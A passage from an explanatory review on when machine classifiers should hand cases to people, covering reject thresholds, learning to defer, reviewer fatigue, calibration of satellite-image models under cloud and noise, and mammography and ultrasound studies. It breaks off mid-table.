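The *area under the risk-coverage curve* is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both errors at the bottom and give 0.13, and a random one would give about 0.40. The area depends on both accuracy and ranking, so a more accurate classifier can have a smaller area even if it ranks its errors worse. It also averages over coverages that nobody would use. A service with staff to check 5% of its maps needs the selective risk at 95% coverage, where the classifier with the smaller area may have the higher risk.

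The curve also shows how quickly the returns from human review diminish. Chow proved that, with exact probabilities, the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejects equals the threshold $t$. The last case the machine rejects has a probability $t$ of being wrong, so removing one more error takes $1/t$ rejects. That is two rejects when $t$ is 50% and fifty when $t$ is 2%.

When the person also makes mistakes, handovers stop being worthwhile at a lower confidence, because each one removes only $(1-p) - h$ errors on average. If the analyst is wrong 10% of the time, handing over a case at 88% confidence prevents 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 errors on average. Preventing one error therefore takes fifty such handovers, which at 2 each cost 100, the same as the error itself.

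Selective risk doesn't count errors on the cases that the machine hands over. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead plot the combined accuracy of person and machine, from 0% coverage, where the person decides every case, to 100%, where the machine does. Such a curve is only as accurate as its assumption about the person. Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, assumed that moderators are always right. One of their classifiers, which looked for toxic comments, had an F1 score of 94.1% alone and 99.4% when moderators decided the most uncertain 24% of comments. This version of F1 equals accuracy here, so moderators who were wrong on 10% of the comments they saw would add 2.4 percentage points of error, which would lower accuracy to about 97% and remove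 nearly half of the improvement.

Andersen and Maalej also propose choosing the threshold without knowing any costs. Review stops when checking the next most uncertain case brings no more benefit than checking a random one. In Chow's terms, the classifier is as likely to be wrong about the last case moderators see as about the average case. For a classifier that errs 6% of the time, this assumes that an error costs about 17 times as much as a review. That ratio might suit comment moderation, but the rule would stop review at the same point even if each error caused a death.

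### Learning to defer

A plain threshold uses a single error rate for the person. But people are more accurate on some cases than on others, and not always on the ones where the machine is least accurate. Suppose a flood mapper is right on 90% of city patches and 80% of mountain patches, while the analyst is right on 99% and 60%. A threshold of 88% sends the mountain patches to the analyst, who is less accurate on them than the mapper, and leaves the city patches with the mapper, although the analyst is more accurate there.

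*Learning to defer* trains the classifier and the handover rule together, using examples of the person's own answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. If $y$ is the true class and $m$ the person's answer, the fewest errors result from handing over whenever

$$P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

that is, when the person is at least as likely to be right on this case as the machine. The network gets one output for each class and an extra one for "defer", and softmax turns all of them into probabilities. For each training example, engineers minimise

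$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term raises the probability of the true class. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on cases the person answered correctly. After training, the system passes a case to the person when "defer" has the highest output. Joint training can also help a small network, which may lose accuracy on cases the person handles well and gain accuracy on the rest.

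All this requires data that a threshold does not. Each training example needs a correct label and the person's answer, so somebody has to record how the analyst answered many cases with known labels. A new analyst with different strengths would need new records. Finding the best pair of classifier and deferral rule is also computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear ones, according to a proof cited by Muric and Minton.

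Without records of human answers, engineers can assign every handover the same penalty. The system then can't learn which cases the person handles well, but it can still learn where the classifier is weak. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) took this approach with medical data in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. They trained 50 networks to predict from hospital records whether a patient had any of a list of chronic conditions, and used disagreement between the networks' votes as the uncertainty score. The networks agreed unanimously on 86% of patients, so a threshold could hand over at most 14%, and F1 among the rest rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. A second network, which learned when to defer from the first networks' outputs and uncertainty scores, reached 0.82 by handing over 49%. Part of the gap arose because counting votes left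 most patients tied at zero uncertainty. For heart attacks, where fewer patients were tied, the two methods did about equally well. Both reached an F1 of at least 0.90, the threshold by deferring 51% of patients and the learned rule by deferring 49%.

### From alerts to corrected errors

Most alerts can be false when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of 114 alerts, and even a real alert does not guarantee a correction. To follow the errors all the way through, take 10,000 cases, of which the machine gets 200 wrong. The trigger catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs. That makes 160 + 490 = 650 alerts, and only about a quarter of them (24.6%) point to an error. In general, if $e$ is the machine's error rate, $s$ the share of errors that the trigger catches and $f$ the share of correct outputs that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

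$$\frac{s\,e}{s\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

For half of its alerts to point to actual errors, the trigger would have to catch 80% of errors while flagging no more than 1.6% of correct outputs.

The alerts then have to pass through a person. Suppose that the analyst responds to 70% of them and corrects 85% of the errors examined. The 200 errors end up as follows:

| What happens to the error | Number |
|---|---|
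| No alert | 40 |
| Alert, but no response | 48 |
| Examined, but not corrected | 17 |
| Corrected | 95 |

A trigger that catches 80% of errors thus leads to fewer than half of them being corrected. Catching 90% would raise the number corrected from 95 to 107. Raising the response rate from 70% to 90% instead would raise it to 122, and might not require changing the classifier. The response rate probably depends on how many of the alerts are false, which experiments with people could test.

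The table also assumes that the analyst never makes a correct output wrong. At a 70% response rate, the analyst examines 343 false alarms. If the analyst wrongly changed one in ten of them, this would add 34 errors and cut the net gain from 95 to 61.

### When staff time is limited

The threshold of 88% assumes that an analyst is always available at a cost of 2 per case. To see what a shortage does, take the same 10,000 cases and sort them by confidence, assuming the confidence is calibrated. The analyst now makes a fresh decision on each case and is wrong 10% of the time. Each row shows the result of handing over that group and all the groups above it:

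| Confidence | Cases | Machine errors | Total handed over | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 160 | 16,200 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 300 | 120 | 12,600 |
| 86% | 350 | 50 | 650 | 105 | 11,800 |
| 98% | 1,350 | 27 | 2,000 | 213 | 25,300 |
| 99.8% | 8,000 | 13 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

With unlimited staff, the cheapest choice is to hand over the top three groups, which are the cases selected by the 88% threshold. This also leaves 105 errors, but the match is a coincidence. Handing over more cases makes the outcome worse. With 2,000 handovers, there are more errors than if the machine had decided everything, because the analyst is wrong on 10% of cases that the machine almost always gets right.

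If each review takes four minutes, 650 of them take about 43 hours. A team with 20 hours can do 300. Its best option is to review the first two groups, which means lowering the threshold to between 70% and 86%. Errors then rise from 105 to 120. The shortage has the same effect as placing a higher value on reviewers' time. Any $r$ between about 4 and 20 leads to the same choice. Chow's 1957 paper also gives a rule for this situation, which minimises errors for a fixed share of rejects.

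The number of doubtful cases also varies from day to day. Suppose haze doubles the number of cases in the three least confident groups. A fixed threshold of 88% then produces 1,300 alerts, and a queue builds up. A fixed quota of 300 avoids the queue, but it sends the team the 200 cases at 50% and only 100 of the 400 cases at 70%. The machine handles the other 300, which the team would have checked on a clear day.

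The order of review should also account for how long each case takes to check. Checking a case at 50% saves 40 in expected error costs, and checking one at 70% saves 20. But if the first takes ten minutes and the second takes two, the second should go first, because it saves 10 per minute rather than 4.

### When the person's error rate changes

All these calculations use a fixed error rate for the person, whatever the hour or workload. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If an analyst's error rate rose from 10% to 20%, the threshold would drop from 88% to 78%.

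A more serious problem for the theory is that the threshold can change the person's error rate. Suppose the analyst in the table is wrong on 10% of cases when handling 300, but on 15% when handling 650. The larger workload then leaves about 138 errors, compared with 120 for the smaller one. If the error rate stayed at 10%, each of the extra 350 handovers would be worth making. But once the analyst's attention is counted, the whole advantage disappears if the extra work raises the error rate from 10% to just over 11%, and few organisations measure their staff precisely enough to detect such a small rise.

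*Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding* (Hyun, Faied and colleagues, 2011) models this loop. A machine passes the cases it labels "unknown" to a person, whose accuracy is highest at a medium workload and no better than chance when idle or fully loaded. Moving the thresholds changes which cases the person sees and, by changing the workload, how accurately the person judges all of them. In the paper's calculations, the person and machine together never did worse than the machine alone, though the result depended on where the search for thresholds started. The relationship between workload and accuracy was an assumption, based on an old psychological law that the paper says may not hold for every person or situation.

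Zhang and colleagues model a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled in a session. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls towards 70%. Chow's rule is no longer best under this model because it judges each case separately, while each handover makes later ones less useful. A system might do better to keep a fairly doubtful case and save the person for a more doubtful one. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to make this choice from the current image and the person's workload so far. At every level of coverage, it beat methods that ignore fatigue. The people in their experiments were simulated, made errors regardless of how hard the image was, and recovered only between sessions.

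Mou and colleagues instead let the system track the person's recent record. They tested this mostly on simulated experts, but also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled 200 images each. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that the system receives the person's answers only on cases it hands over. If it stops sending cases to a tired analyst, it cannot detect that the analyst has recovered. Sending an occasional case just to check would help.

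Time pressure matters most when the person has to take over continuous control. Suppose a driver responds wrongly 5% of the time with ten seconds' warning and 50% of the time with two, and everything else stays the same. The confidence threshold for handing over is then 93% in the first case and 48% in the second. With two seconds left, a handover makes sense only if the car is more likely to fail than to cope. But a car can usually estimate its chance of failure better two seconds ahead than ten, so waiting makes the estimate more accurate while making the driver more likely to respond wrongly. Chow's rule covers whether to hand over but not when, which doesn't matter for a task like reading a cheque, where a smudged digit looks the same an hour later.

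## Tests on satellite and aerial images

Satellite images are a hard test for uncertainty scores because new disasters seldom look like those in the training data. A flood may hit a river basin that appears in no training image, cloud may cover the area for days, and the first satellite to pass over may carry a sensor absent from the training data. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) note in *Distribution Shifts at Scale* that models also lose accuracy in regions with few training images, such as sub-Saharan Africa.

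The labels used to check a system's output arrive late and can be wrong. According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025), experts are slow and expensive, so many datasets rely on volunteers or on people without training in the subject. Even a careful label may not show what an emergency service needs to know. A flood label, for example, records the water visible when the satellite passes rather than the flood at its height, and some of that water may be a permanent lake.

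Most published tests are easier than real use. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, examined how 137 studies of floods, wildfires and other hazards tested their models. In 48 of them the main test split the data at random, so pictures of the same flood could be in both the training and the test set. The main test used a new event in 31 studies, a new region in 25 and a new sensor in 2. Sixteen of the 137 studies estimated uncertainty, and two of those produced calibrated probabilities.

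Tests on real shifts mostly measure accuracy. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared models on places, periods and sensors absent from training. Lehmann and colleagues report that all of the models did roughly 15 to 20 percent worse under these conditions. A service could cope with that loss if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

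Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on models trained on satellite data and found no calibration measure in any of them. They then tested 16 *encoders*, the part of a network that turns an image into an embedding. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The encoders' weights were frozen, and only a small "head" on top of each was trained for the task. The tasks came from four classification datasets, with 10 to 45 classes, and five segmentation datasets, in which the model labels every pixel as, say, building or field.

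They trained the heads on clean images and then degraded the test images in three ways, at five grades each. Simulated cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at grade 1 and all of them at grade 5. The other two were sensor noise and the smear caused by a moving satellite. The segmentation tests left out cloud because one of those datasets has cloud as a label. Averages for the classification tests were as follows:

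| Test images | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

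Nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. Under grade 3 cloud, the expected calibration error averaged about 0.35 across all 16 encoders, so average confidence may have been as high as 69% while accuracy was 34%. A threshold chosen on clean images would probably hand more cases to operators under cloud than in clear conditions, but still far too few.

The satellite-trained encoders were about as accurate as the photograph-trained ones on clean images but had higher ECE under every corruption at every grade. In the segmentation tests, heavy blur multiplied the pixel-level ECE of the satellite-trained encoders by 4.75 on average, compared with 3.47 for the photograph-trained ones, although the quality of the maps fell by similar amounts.

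An engineer also could not have picked the right encoder in advance. The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under grade 3 cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none). Swin-Tiny, a small network trained on photographs, had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, the lowest under cloud of grade 2 or higher, and an average ECE under blur.

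### Handing over the least confident tenth

Lehmann and colleagues also simulated a handover in which the machine gives a human operator the 10% of images with the lowest confidence scores. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few of the most overconfident encoders the handover slightly lowered accuracy.

Part of that decline is arithmetic, because even a score that put only errors in the discarded tenth would raise an accuracy of $a$ to at most $a/0.9$. The gain would be 9 percentage points at 84% accuracy, but less than 2 points at 15%. A small gain under heavy cloud is therefore weak evidence about how well confidence ranks the cases.

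The *excess* area under the risk-coverage curve is a better guide. It is the area for the actual ranking minus the area for a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. In the earlier example of five patches it would be about 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07. It too depends on accuracy, so it helps to know what a random order would give. With a large number of cases, a random order has a selective risk of $1-a$ at every coverage $c$. A perfect order has none until coverage exceeds $a$, and after that a risk of $(c-a)/c$. The difference between the two areas is

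$$(1-a) - \int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc = -a \ln a$$

Putting the average accuracies into this formula gives a rough yardstick for the measured values:

| Test images | Excess area, ranked by confidence | Excess area, random order | Best possible gain from handing over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.15 | 9.3 points |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 | 1.7 points |

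On clean images, ranking by confidence leaves about a quarter of the excess area that a random ranking leaves. This rises to about half under grade 3 cloud and about 70% under grade 5. Averaging over encoders and datasets of different accuracy slightly overstates how well confidence performs, but confidence still picked out errors better than chance under moderately heavy cloud.

So the ranking got much worse but still had some value. The bigger problem for a service is that when two-thirds of the answers are wrong, it should hand over most of the images, not a tenth of them, and an average confidence near 69% does little to show this.

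### Three attempted remedies

Temperature scaling changed little on average. Under grade 3 cloud, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph-trained ones. The temperature was fitted on 400 clean images, as it would be in practice, because labelled images of future weather aren't available. Scaling made Swin-Tiny's calibration clearly worse, raising its ECE under grade 3 cloud by 0.069. Presumably that network was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on all images.

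Ensembles helped some encoders and not others. With Prithvi, a satellite-trained encoder, the ensemble lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.026 at grade 3 but raised it by 0.027 at grade 5. These ensembles were weak because their five members were linear heads on the same frozen encoder and received the same embedding. Fully separate networks, which give deep ensembles their usual advantage, might have disagreed more.

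The third remedy replaced the linear head with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that keeps a range of functions compatible with the training data, not just the best-fitting one. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But it raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108, so a service that processes mostly clear images would have worse calibration on most of them. It also took more resources to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders and needed retuning.

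### Why confidence may stay high

Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite-trained encoders are too rigid. If cloud barely changes an image's embedding, the head receives nearly the same input and its confidence hardly changes. The embedding can still lose the detail that separates one class from another, so the answer can change from right to wrong without a drop in confidence.

Rigidity measures how similarly a set of images is arranged in the embedding before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement. The satellite-trained encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph-trained ones 0.61. Images whose embeddings moved further tended to get lower confidence, but the correlation was only −0.17 for the photograph-trained encoders and −0.07 for the satellite-trained ones. The worst cases for a handover are images whose embedding moved more than the median,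 whose confidence stayed above 90% and whose label was wrong. These made up about 14% of images for the satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the photograph-trained ones.

The paper calls this a hypothesis because all the evidence is correlational. Panopticon, an encoder that can take input from any satellite sensor, was rigid but the least overconfident in this analysis. The two groups also differ in size, design and training method. For instance, training on photographs usually includes blurred and recoloured copies, which might teach an encoder to register such changes. Separating these causes would require encoders that differ only in their training images, and nobody has built such a set for this purpose.

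The results have other limits. The corruptions were simulated, and grade 5 cloud hides nearly the whole scene, so an analyst could not label the image either. A separate cloud detector could reject such images before they reach the classifier. The tests used only simple heads on frozen encoders, which is common practice, but retraining the whole network might change how its confidence behaves. The remedies and the simulated handover were tested only on classification, not on the pixel-by-pixel maps that a flood service would use.

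### Signals from outside the prediction

If a network's own confidence is unreliable, information from elsewhere might do better. This is the idea behind SHRUG-FM, the system by Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues that replaces doubtful maps with a "no prediction" mark. It draws on three kinds of signal:

- Terrain and location: elevation, slope, land cover and similar features, each expressed as a percentile of the encoder's training data, plus the density of training images nearby.
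- The embedding: the distance to the nearest cluster of training images, and how much closer that cluster is than all the others.
- The model's uncertainty: average member entropy and mutual information from an ensemble, averaged over the area where the map shows an event.

A decision tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions combines the signals. One of the trees for burn scars first rejects images that don't clearly belong to one cluster, then rejects those with high mutual information. A reviewer can read such a tree to see why the system withheld a map. To build one, the researchers need maps already known to be good or bad.

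They tested it on real burn scars in the United States, floods around the world and landslides from 28 events. A map counted as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, as before, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. On this basis, 33% of burn-scar maps, 21% of flood maps and 53% of landslide maps failed.

For burn scars, keeping only the half of the maps that the tree rated safest cut the failure rate to 9.0%, compared with 13.7% when the maps were ranked by mutual information alone. On floods, the two methods were nearly equal at half coverage (10.7% and 10.8%), and mutual information was slightly better when the system kept three-quarters of the maps. On landslides, more than 40% of the kept maps still failed at half coverage with either method. However, the tree had the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve on all three tasks, which is the paper's main evidence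 for combining the signals.

But the paper also reports results for the tree with only some of the signals, and these suggest a different conclusion. The figures are areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. A random order would give an area roughly equal to the overall failure rate.

| Signals given to the tree | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
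| Uncertainty and embedding | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Embedding only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Terrain and location only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |
| Random order | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Terrain and location alone were no better than chance, and adding them to the other signals made the results slightly worse. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the terrain signals because people can interpret them. All 30 flood trees they trained used the density of nearby training images, yet the trees did better without it. The embedding may help on landslides, but with 68 test patches the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

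Most of the advantage over a plain uncertainty score seems to come from the tree itself. On burn scars, ranking by mutual information gave an area of 0.240, while a tree using only uncertainty scores gave 0.138. On floods, the areas were 0.159 and 0.104. The tree had learned from past failures how to use the scores, such as at what level they start to matter and how to combine the two.

### Do the two studies conflict?

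Lehmann and colleagues find that a model's own confidence breaks down on degraded images, whereas SHRUG-FM, by Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, gets results that depend on the model's own uncertainty. The two studies' tests hardly overlap, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues filtered their flood patches for cloud, apparently keeping only those with up to 10% cover, half that of the mildest grade in the other study. On clean images, Lehmann and colleagues also found that confidence ranks errors well. SHRUG-FM used an ensemble of large decoders, while Lehmann and colleagues used linear heads, and its decision tree was trained on failures from the same datasets that supplied the test images. Together, the studies suggest that a model's uncertainty is useful on new events seen under ordinary conditions but much less useful as the images degrade.

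Signals other than a network's confidence might work where confidence fails. The best evidence for this comes from Ekim and colleagues, whose method, TARDIS, uses a network's internal activations to detect unfamiliar images. It runs known images and a batch of new, unlabelled ones through the network and clusters their activations. It labels new images as unfamiliar if their clusters contain few known ones, then trains a simple classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

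TARDIS worked well on real changes of place and disaster. Its AUROC was 0.89 for telling eastern from western Europe, 0.93 for two Californian wildfires and 1.00 for floods in Nepal and the American Midwest. Results varied more when land-cover classes were left out of training. TARDIS always identified sea and lakes as new, but its AUROC for highways was 0.56, close to guessing. A version that used the true labels reached only 0.63, so the network's activations hardly distinguished highways from the classes it was trained on.

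However, models don't always mislabel unfamiliar images. A trigger that perfectly separated Nepal from the Midwest would hand over every image of a Midwestern flood, including those that the model maps correctly. Such a trigger is useful for deciding whether to deploy a model in a new region, but it doesn't help an analyst who has time to check only one image in twenty.

Lehmann and colleagues also suggest using the embedding to build a better trigger. But if cloud barely moves an embedding, as they hypothesize, a distance score computed from the embedding will barely rise. They detected the movement by comparing clean and clouded versions of the same image, whereas a service has only the clouded one. None of these studies compares confidence with outside signals on the same badly degraded images, a test that would settle which is the better trigger.

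### Pixels and whole images

A map contains thousands of predictions, so a service also has to decide whether to hand over pixels or whole images. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tested both options on a dataset of French crop fields and a global dataset of forest types. Uncertainty scores were mediocre at finding the pixels that a network had mislabelled, but their average over an image closely tracked the quality of the whole map. This favours handing over images, as SHRUG-FM does, though the analyst must then search each one for the mistakes.

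The design of the network mattered more than the uncertainty method. In the crop tests, a transformer, which relates each part of an image to every other part, was clearly better at flagging its own wrong pixels than two designs that relied more on local filters. Ensembles produced the best maps but were no better than single networks at flagging errors. Plain confidence flagged errors better than either entropy or disagreement between ensemble members.

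Rey and colleagues also added noise to parts of the images to test whether uncertainty would reveal the damaged areas. It did so only when the noise was much stronger than anything in training. A network trained on equally noisy images mapped such images better, but its uncertainty no longer marked the noisy areas. This is partly good for handover, since a network that handles noise well needs less help. But an analyst could not use its uncertainty map to detect a failing sensor.

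These findings look more favourable than those of Lehmann and colleagues, whose segmentation tests also included sensor noise. One difference is that Rey and colleagues damaged only part of each image and asked whether those pixels stood out from the clean ones around them. When noise covers the whole image, there are no clean pixels for comparison, and a service with a fixed threshold depends on the score's absolute level.

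### Two earlier proposals

In 2024, Bhattacharjee and Jung proposed that a satellite could check for a failing sensor by tracking the average size of its conformal prediction sets in orbit. An average well above its usual value would show that the images no longer resemble those used for calibration. The check needs little computing and no labels.

The sets grew with simulated noise for the network ResNet50, but not for overconfident networks. ResNet50's average set reached 4.4 classes even under the weakest Gaussian noise, early enough for a useful warning. Such a warning can depend heavily on the error rate. MobileNetV2's average set grew by up to 87% with an error rate of 10%, but hardly at all with error rates of 5% or 20%.

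Later tests of 16 encoders make it harder to follow the earlier advice to choose a network whose entropy rises with noise, because calibration on clean images did not predict calibration on degraded ones. An engineer would have to test each candidate on the kinds of noise expected in orbit. Even ResNet50 was badly overconfident in the 16-encoder tests, with an ECE of 0.44 under grade 3 sensor noise, though those tests used a different head and a frozen encoder.

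*Uncertainty-Based Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning for Land Cover Segmentation* (García Rodríguez, Vitrià and Mora, 2020) covers what happens after the alert. The researchers worked with the mapping institute of Catalonia, whose maps have legal consequences and which required at least 90% accuracy. One network sorted each pixel of a satellite image into one of 39 kinds of land cover, and a second predicted whether the first was right. The system then grouped the least certain pixels into larger patches and marked these for human interpreters, because scattered single pixels are impractical to review.

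Sending half of the pixels for review gave an overall accuracy of 90%. The researchers did not use interpreters, because checking a region of 900 million pixels would have taken people months. They assumed instead that every reviewed pixel would match the reference map. Under that assumption, all the errors, which make up 10% of all pixels, were in the half that the machine kept, so it mislabelled one in five of the pixels with the lowest uncertainty. If interpreters had mislabelled 10% of the pixels they reviewed, overall accuracy would have been 85%, below the institute's minimum.

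SHRUG-FM later also trained a second model on the first model's mistakes, but used a small decision tree, which people can read, instead of a network. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend sending the withheld maps to analysts and showing them which signals led to the decision, but their tests didn't include analysts either.

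## Tests in medicine, robotics and text

In the satellite tests, uncertainty scores ranked errors fairly well on new events seen under ordinary conditions, but confidence stayed far too high when cloud or noise degraded the images. Tests on medical scans and bank records mostly show the same pattern. Unlike the satellite studies, some of the medical studies also include human answers to the same cases, which makes it possible to estimate how well a person and a machine would perform together.

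### Ovarian ultrasound

Konuk, Welch and colleagues' *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024) uses a dataset with an unusually full record of human judgement. It covers 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 doctors assessed each examination, and laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the correct diagnosis.

The researchers trained networks to classify the tumours and then replayed the cases, using a network's diagnosis when its certainty was above a threshold and a doctor's recorded assessment otherwise. The doctors also made more mistakes on patients the networks were unsure about than on other patients, but they still made fewer than the networks did, so handing over those cases was worthwhile.

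For all seven kinds of network, some intermediate level of coverage gave better results than either the doctors or the network alone. On scans from 15 devices not used in training, the combined F1 was about 4% higher than for either alone, and the system needed 75% less of the doctors' time. That figure seems to mean that doctors saw about one patient in four. Those patients are harder than average and may take longer, so the real time saving could be smaller.

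Referring more patients to doctors improved the results up to a point, then made them worse. The best referral rate depended heavily on the method. At familiar hospitals, it was 5% for a network with temperature scaling (95% coverage) and 40% for an ensemble trained to keep its members different (60% coverage). A hospital using the ensemble would therefore refer eight times as many patients. The methods' summary scores were nearly identical, however, so the combined result may change little across a wide range of thresholds.

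These figures are best cases because, for each kind of network, Konuk and colleagues report the uncertainty score that gave the lowest combined error, at the coverage that worked best on the test patients. A hospital has to choose the score and coverage beforehand, and the researchers warn that a threshold set on familiar scans may not suit unfamiliar ones.

The study also tested two hospitals absent from training:

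| Method | F1, familiar → new hospitals | ECE, familiar → new | AUROC for detecting errors, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 → 0.723 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.727 → 0.760 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.759 → 0.732 | 0.043 → 0.070 | 0.771 → 0.719 |
| Ensemble | 0.787 → 0.760 | 0.027 → 0.037 | 0.747 → 0.752 |

The networks were less accurate at the new hospitals, but their calibration and ranking remained good. A change of hospital is a much milder shift than heavy cloud, because the scan still shows the tumour.

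### Mammograms: uncertainty or risk

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. In 2025 Verboom and colleagues tested a rule that lets an AI system decide alone when it is confident and leaves the decision to two radiologists when it is not. They used 41,469 stored mammograms from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*. The system estimated the probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of each mammogram. The uncertainty score was the entropy of that estimate, so the mammograms with probabilities nearest 50% went to the radiologists.

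*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations. Healthcare in Europe reports that 6.6 cancers were detected and 23.7 women recalled for further tests per 1,000 examinations, both similar to standard double reading. In *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to find out how much reading time the rule would save.

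A prospective test, which runs a system on new patients as they arrive, can reveal problems that tests on stored scans miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes both kinds of test for Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared a similar share of healthy women. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold for separating suspected cancer from normal scans had to change. A threshold for handing cases to a human depends on the same kind of score, so it could also need to change.

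A large Swedish trial, known as MASAI, did let an AI system change who read the scans, but it used a risk score instead of an uncertainty score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The two kinds of score lead to quite different handovers:

| AI system's estimate | Readers under the uncertainty rule | Readers in the Swedish trial |
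|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly no cancer | None | One |
| Could be either | Two | One or two, depending on the risk |
| Almost certainly cancer | None; the woman is recalled | Two |

The trial randomised 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44.2% less screen reading. False positives did not rise significantly. If every reading counts equally, about 88% of scans had one reader instead of two. The uncertainty rule would have cut readings by about 38%, so the risk rule saved slightly more work even though a radiologist looked at every scan. However, the two studies covered different populations.

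Detecting more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted cancers found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial could show that the AI-supported group did no worse on this measure, but not that it did better. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, puts sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

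These results are much stronger evidence than a replay, because radiologists worked under the new system with real patients. But the software also gave them decision support while they read, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of sending each scan to the right number of readers.

A system can also hand over only parts of a case. In sleep medicine, *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes a program that labels the sleep stages in a recording and uses entropy to pick segments for human review. Across 20 recordings, this targeted review raised agreement with the reference labels by an average of 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It took 60% less time than reviewing everything.

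### A robot that leaves the picture blank

Engineers often develop software for search-and-rescue robots using simulated scenes. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs on rendered images of a disaster arena and on photographs of a physical version of the same arena.

A brain-inspired network called BCPNN sorts small patches of terrain into ground, grass, gravel and wood. It was right on 60% of simulated patches and 58% of real ones, with an average confidence of about 98% on both. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.385 on simulated patches to 0.403 on real ones. This rise may be chance, because the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.022 to +0.059 once the researchers allowed for the similarity between patches from the same photograph. The network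 was already overconfident in the simulator, so an engineer could have found the problem there.

The other program, YOLOv8m-seg, outlines objects and surfaces. It seemed to improve enormously on real photographs:

| | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
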